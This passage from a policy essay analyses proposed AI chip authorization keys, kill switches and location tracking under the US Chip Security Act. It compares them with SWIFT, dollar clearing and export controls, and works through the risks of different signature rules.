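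The clause about kill switches is in the June text, but it is weaker than its supporters have suggested. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), from an advocacy group that backed the bill, described the March version as ensuring that the required mechanisms would not affect how chips function. The June clause says only that nothing in the section may be read as directing the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in approved places.)

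The bill may allow Commerce to require operating licences for chips, even though it does not direct the department to do so. The later studies must cover methods of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and an operating licence could fit that description. If Commerce finds a stronger mechanism appropriate, it "may" require it within two years of finishing the study. Another clause preserves all the department's existing powers under export control law.

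A company fighting such a requirement would also have good arguments. The Act's purpose is to detect diversion, and every mechanism it lists shows where a chip is or who has it. A court might decide that a kill switch is something quite different, and the clause would at least be evidence that Congress was uneasy about the idea. So the June text neither requires nor prohibits an operating licence, though it probably makes one harder to impose.

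In early December 2026, congressional leaders still planned to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence act. Faisal reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, described its aim as tagging chips that leave the United States so that officials can tell which country they go to. The leaders had not released the final text, so the public did not yet know whether negotiators had kept the kill-switch clause.

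## Would chip-authorization keys follow the same path?

Nobody has yet had the chance to misuse a chip-authorization key, so predictions about such keys rest on what governments did with SWIFT, dollar clearing and the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which extends American export controls to goods made abroad. The argument from those precedents has five premises.

1. AI developers around the world depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips, so a key that those chips needed in order to run would be a hub.
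2. At least one government would have legal authority over that hub and institutions able to use it.
3. Governments in that position have used their hubs against more targets, and for more purposes, than they first announced.
4. Expiry dates, courts and promises of neutrality have seldom stopped them.
5. The keys do not differ from earlier hubs in any way that would change the outcome.

If all five hold, governments would probably withhold keys eventually to win political disputes. Much depends on the design. A single issuer, such as Nvidia or the US Commerce Department, could license each chip separately. Several governments could jointly approve each chip's licence. Or three international bodies could publish one weekly signature for all chips, as Buterin has proposed.

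### Would the keys form a hub?

The United States makes few of the world's advanced chips but designs most of them. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* applies Farrell and Newman's theory to this position and puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chip design at 70% to 95%. A lock in Nvidia's designs would reach most of the world's AI data centres, wherever the chips were made.

Banks came to depend on SWIFT before they had reason to fear it, but buyers of a locked chip would know about the lock before paying. China was already suspicious of Nvidia's chips in 2025, before any law required tracking, let alone locks.

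Allies can have similar doubts about American weapons. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly because they fear the United States could control it through its software. Kellerman cites officials who say the F-35 has no kill switch. But the jet needs constant maintenance, software updates and intelligence data, and the United States can block all of these.

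The US government has failed before to get a mechanism of this kind adopted. Only one commercial phone ever included the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Political support for the chip collapsed after an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in 1994.

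But buyers of advanced AI chips might not be able to avoid a lock the way phone buyers could avoid Clipper. Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* points out that all the most advanced AI chips depend on American technology at some stage. The United States could therefore use the FDPR to make a lock a condition of export, even for chips that foreign companies design. A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) shows how this might happen with tracking. It would have let Commerce write a new version of the FDPR for AI chips, partly to "ensure global competitiveness" of American ones. The worry was presumably that customers would prefer a rival's untracked chips.

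Outside China, the keys would form a hub as long as nobody could sell comparable chips that didn't need them. China already has its own chips, though weaker ones, and every locked chip would give it another reason to improve them.

### Who could order a chip to stop?

Nvidia, an American company, designs its chips and writes their firmware. If it also issued the licence keys, the US government would hardly need new institutions to control the company. The Commerce Department already decides which foreign buyers may have advanced chips, and the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, forbids Americans to provide services to anyone on its sanctions list.

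Renewing chip licences for a company on OFAC's sanctions list would very probably count as a prohibited service. If OFAC added the owner of a data centre in Dubai to the list, Nvidia would have to stop renewing that owner's licences the same day, and the chips would stop working when their allowances ran out. Existing sanctions law would turn the keys into a weapon without anyone in Washington having to decide to do so. The International Criminal Court already relies on a temporary American licence for its business software. If it owned locked chips, it would also need American permission to run them.

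Moving the issuer abroad would have a limited effect. Even if a Dutch agency signed the licences under Dutch law, American companies would still design the chips and decide whose signatures the circuits accept.

Joint approval could even increase the number of governments able to cut someone off. If the United States, the EU and China each had to approve every chip's licence, any of them could cut off a laboratory in Brazil by refusing. If one approval were enough, both the laboratory and a smuggler would need only one friendly government. Requiring two of the three approvals would give the laboratory some protection from a single hostile government and make smuggling harder than requiring one.

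With a common weekly signature, legal authority would depend on where the three international bodies signing it had their headquarters, staff and bank accounts. No treaty or statute yet creates such signers, so the theory's condition about institutions is not met. Governments could build those institutions, but they could also pressure them. The United States could threaten a signer with sanctions like those it imposed on the International Criminal Court, to make it either stop signing or continue.

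Some chip restrictions would not need anyone to issue keys. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND called "fixed set", which would let a chip connect only to certain approved chips or limit how fast chips could communicate. This would prevent smugglers from combining thousands of games-console chips into a supercomputer. The restriction would not need renewing, so no government could later threaten to withhold renewal. Castro opposes kill switches but considers this proposal much less controversial.

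### Would a narrow purpose stay narrow?

SWIFT's founders built it to carry messages, and governments repurposed it to block payments. A chip-authorization key would be designed to stop chips, so stopping a smuggled one would be its intended use. Keys would follow SWIFT's path only if the issuer began to choose its targets for political reasons.

Vipra expects this step and calls it function creep, the spread of a law or technology beyond its original purpose. Her example is facial recognition, which police introduce to find missing children and then use for mass surveillance. She adds that a government could use hardware controls against the competitors of companies it favoured.

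Castro's example of how an operating licence would work already goes beyond smuggling. Nvidia sells 10,000 chips to a company in India, which either resells them to a Chinese company or uses them to provide computing power to the Chinese military. In both cases Nvidia or the US government could refuse to renew the licences. But in the second case the chips are still in India with the company that bought them, which would lose the use of them because of who its customer is.

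The same refusal would work on chips in an allied country during a trade dispute. The legal basis would be weaker but probably not absent, because American export control law covers foreign policy as well as national security. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act lists, among the aims of stronger chip security mechanisms, "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Secretary of Commerce considers appropriate. With a mandate that broad, officials would not need to repurpose the mechanisms. The draft also mentions studying "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which comes close to describing an operating licence.

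Control over chips after sale has already expanded quickly without keys. Nvidia is making its once-optional tracking software compulsory for foreign companies that rent out its chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that any company that rents out its chips must also give Nvidia a list of its customers before it is allocated any. Nvidia can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Nvidia is applying the new American rules on rented chips worldwide and supports putting them into law.

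These changes are good evidence that monitoring expands, but weaker evidence about shutdown, which Nvidia rejected outright in August 2025. Some of the new demands also have commercial reasons, since a company with too few chips to fill its orders wants to know who will use them.

The internet's naming system is the best example of a government leaving a hub alone, and Washington held back partly because American companies profited from an open internet. Chip designers also profit from foreign customers, but Washington has already given up much of that business for the sake of its controls. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal. The commercial reasons for restraint would be stronger with customers in Europe or the Gulf, who still buy.

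Courts would probably protect foreign owners of locked chips even less than they protected Bank Mellat. The bank's lawsuits took years, and a data centre that needed new licences every day could stop within a day of being refused one. Most successful challenges to American economic powers came from Americans, such as importers and users of Tornado Cash. If the locks applied only to exported chips, few Americans would have reason to sue. If they applied to all chips, American cloud companies would have as much to lose as anyone, which favours a common signature.

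### Could anyone misuse a signature that works for everyone?

Buterin designed his proposal to avoid singling out targets for political reasons. He writes in *d/acc* that export controls assume "our side" deserves trust and the other side does not, and he would prefer limits that apply equally to everyone. He also argues that a purely legal order to shut down would probably end up including exemptions for armed forces. Under his design, military and civilian chips would need the same signatures to run.

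The design would make it hard to exclude one country but not others, because the signers could not keep the signatures from one country once another had them. A common type of digital signature is only 64 bytes long, so someone could read all three signatures over the telephone to an engineer in Tehran.

This equality would last only if every large AI computer had the lock. Vipra objects that other countries could not verify whether the United States also made chips without hardware controls, or put back doors in the ones it sold. Buterin suggests random inspections, but inspectors can examine only the chips they know about.

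Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power. Country A has 35 units on locked chips and 5 on secret chips without locks, and everyone else has 60 units on locked chips. If the signatures stop, the world loses 95% of its computing power, which is within Buterin's target of 90 to 99%, but country A's share rises from 40% to 100%. In any pause that left some chips running, it would matter who owned them.

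Buterin's exemption for consumer devices would also come under pressure. He expects that laptops will probably be able to do in five years anything a supercomputer can do today, and he regards the scheme as temporary. The signers' governments might then want to extend the lock to smaller machines, much as American officials in the 1980s insisted on controlling ordinary personal computers. Buterin thinks people would strongly resist the nuisance of going online once a week. That seems optimistic, because most laptops and phones already go online every day.

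### The power to refuse a signature

A signer that could not single out one country could still threaten all of them by refusing to sign, much as Hungary used its vote on renewing EU sanctions to win concessions. A signer whose agreement was essential would have that opportunity every week, whereas Hungary usually had it every six months.

EU sanctions lapse if governments cannot agree to renew them, which frees the target, whereas disagreement among the signers in Buterin's scheme would stop everyone's chips. The weekly deadline would limit how long a chip could run without permission, but not how long the signers kept their power.

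A halt would hurt some countries more than others. If one signer answered to a government with 2% of the world's AI chips, that government could threaten a halt that would hurt the owner of 60% about thirty times as much. Its threat would be more believable than the same threat from the owner of 60%, because it would have less to lose. Control of SWIFT and dollar clearing favours large financial powers, but an all-or-nothing veto could favour a country with little AI industry, or one with a secret stock of unlocked chips.

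The number of required signatures affects the risk of both accidents and threats. If each of three signers independently withholds its signature in 0.1% of weeks, a rule requiring all three signatures has about a 14% chance of causing a stoppage in any given year, or about one stoppage every six years.

If two signatures are enough, the chips stop only when at least two signers fail in the same week. The probability of that is

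3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

Over 52 weeks this comes to about 0.016%, or one stoppage in roughly 6,400 years.

The two-of-three rule also makes a deliberate pause harder, because a single signer that saw signs of a dangerous AI system could not stop the chips. A government opposed to a pause would have to keep only two signers on its side, whereas under a three-of-three rule it would have to persuade or pressure all three.

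Another way to prevent accidental halts would be to require all three signatures but accept each one from either the current week or the previous week. The chips would then stop only if the same signer failed two weeks in a row. If failures in different weeks were independent, the chance of this in a year would be about 0.015%, almost the same as under the two-of-three rule. But one signer could still stop the chips on purpose by refusing to sign for two weeks.

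| Rule | Chance of a chance stoppage in a year | Who can pause all chips? | Who can threaten to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | About 14% | Any one signer | Any one signer |
| Two of three | About 0.016% | Any two signers | Two signers acting together |
| Three of three, with one week's grace | About 0.015% | Any one signer, a week later | Any one signer, with a week's delay |

These figures hold only if the signers fail independently. If a cyberattack or a shared software fault had a 0.01% chance each week of stopping all three at once, it would add about 0.5 percentage points to the annual risk, over thirty times the original risk under the two-of-three rule. Political decisions are not independent random events either. A government with authority over two of the three signers could by itself pause or threaten everyone under any of these rules, so the signers would need to be in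 different jurisdictions and not exposed to the same government's sanctions.

### Who designs the next chip?

Spreading the signers across several countries would prevent one government from deciding alone to stop a chip, but it would not give those countries any control over how American companies designed later chips.

A manufacturer cannot change a lock in the circuits of a chip it has already sold, but a lock in firmware is easier to change. *The Chip Security Act* (2025), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Act, suggests that Nvidia could add location checks through a standard firmware update, even to chips it has already exported. An update could also change which signatures the firmware accepts, if the chips' owners installed it.

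New chips could have any lock the manufacturer chose or its government required. The United States could honour an agreement on common signatures for existing chips, then order Nvidia to include a second lock, with individual American licences, in the next generation. If the world bought twice as much computing power each year as the year before, a new design could account for three-quarters of all the computing power ever sold within two years.

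Other countries would have some ways to resist. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, as Kellerman notes, and the Dutch government could restrict their export. An agreement could also let inspectors examine new designs. But if American companies still dominated design, countries that left the agreement would lose access to the best chips.

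Supporters of on-chip controls hope the technology could make agreements easier by letting rivals verify each other's behaviour. Vipra cites international relations research concluding that trust has to come before an agreement. That may be too strict, since arms control inspections exist because the parties do not fully trust each other. But inspectors must be able to check both sides, and a chip lock whose design only one side controls would not satisfy the other.

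### Could tracking replace export bans?

Supporters of location verification say it would let the United States sell more chips, because officials could be more confident about where the chips went. The original May 2025 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) anticipated "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries.

The cost would be small for a company of Nvidia's size. CSIS, although sceptical of the Act, estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. At $30,000 a chip, $12.5 million would buy about 400 chips.

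So far, tracking and restrictions have grown together. Congressional leaders plan to pass the Chip Security Act alongside the ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China. Supporters mostly promised easier sales to partners, not to China, so this plan does not contradict them. Southeast Asia is a better comparison, where Commerce's new licence requirements came in the same month as Nvidia's announcement of mandatory tracking. The promise still seems untested, because the Act has not passed and Commerce has not been able to relax controls under it.

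Location checks also miss much of what officials want to know, such as who is using a chip. A chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, as CSIS observes. A chip that doesn't respond to a check may not have been moved, because some data centres have no outside internet connection and large operators do not run all their chips at once. Officials who want to control use as well as location will keep asking for customer lists and rental licences.

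Tracking could also trigger shutdown directly. Kellerman discusses a proposal by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang for chips that could switch themselves off if moved to an unauthorised area. Shutting off such a chip would not require anyone to refuse a licence, and whoever decided which areas were authorised would hold the power to coerce.

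### What would a key add to a ban on sales?

The United States can already refuse to sell chips. How much it would gain from also being able to switch off chips already sold depends on how quickly it wants results.

Suppose a country has 100,000 advanced chips and a fifth of them wear out each year. After two years without new supplies, it still has 60,000. If the chips needed licences to run and the issuer stopped renewing them, the country could lose the use of all 100,000 within days.

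If the target's rivals double their computing power every year, after two years they have four times as much, while the target has 60% of what it had. Its computing power relative to theirs has fallen by 85%. A ban on sales therefore does most of the damage in a long competition over AI, even without keys. But a ban does almost nothing in a crisis that lasts a week, when withheld keys could stop hospitals, banks and laboratories that depended on the chips.

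Keys would also defeat an obvious way of preparing for a ban, which is to stockpile chips as Huawei did. A stockpile of chips that needed regular licences would be useless without the issuer's cooperation. (American cloud companies can already cut off customers who rent their chips, so the new power would mainly affect chips that foreigners own.)

That extra power would give buyers a stronger reason to switch suppliers, but switching would be slow. Kellerman cites estimates that the EU was on course for 11.7% of the global chip manufacturing market by 2030, short of its 20% goal. He expects American power over chips to fade if China develops good alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Even a modest supplier of unlocked chips could help a target considerably, as the first alternative to a dominant hub usually does. Vipra warns that the locks might then fail to hold back China while still giving governments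 and companies more control over everyone else's chips.

### The keys beside the earlier instruments

The key designs differ from one another at least as much as SWIFT differs from dollar clearing. Location verification cannot stop a chip from running, but this section includes it for comparison.

| Instrument | Can it single out a target? | Who has authority over it? | What does its use reveal? | How easily can a target leave? | Who must agree to a cut-off? |
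|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | Yes, bank by bank | The EU by law, the United States through pressure | The parties and sums in payment messages | With difficulty, using slower or smaller networks | All 27 EU governments for an EU order; SWIFT alone in 2018 |
| Dollar clearing | Yes, any bank or person | The United States | The parties and sums in payments through New York | Hardly at all while its trading partners want dollars | The US government alone |
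| FDPR | Yes, by company, country or product | The United States, through toolmakers and their customers | Mainly what sellers know and report | Over years, by building chips without American tools | The US government alone |
| Location verification | Only by guiding later refusals to sell | The United States, through chip designers and exporters | Roughly where a chip is, and often who has it | By evading checks or buying untracked chips | Nobody, since it cannot stop a chip |
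| Licence for each chip, one issuer | Yes, chip by chip | The issuer's government, and the United States through American designers | Which chips request renewal, and probably who owns them | By replacing its chips | One issuer |
| Licence for each chip, joint approval | Yes, chip by chip | Each approving government, and the United States through American designers | The same, perhaps shared among governments | By replacing its chips | One government if all must approve; two under a two-of-three rule |
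| One signature for all chips | No | The signers' host governments, and the United States through American designers | Nothing about individual chips | By replacing its chips or keeping unlocked ones | One signer under a three-of-three rule, two under a two-of-three rule, and only for everyone at once |
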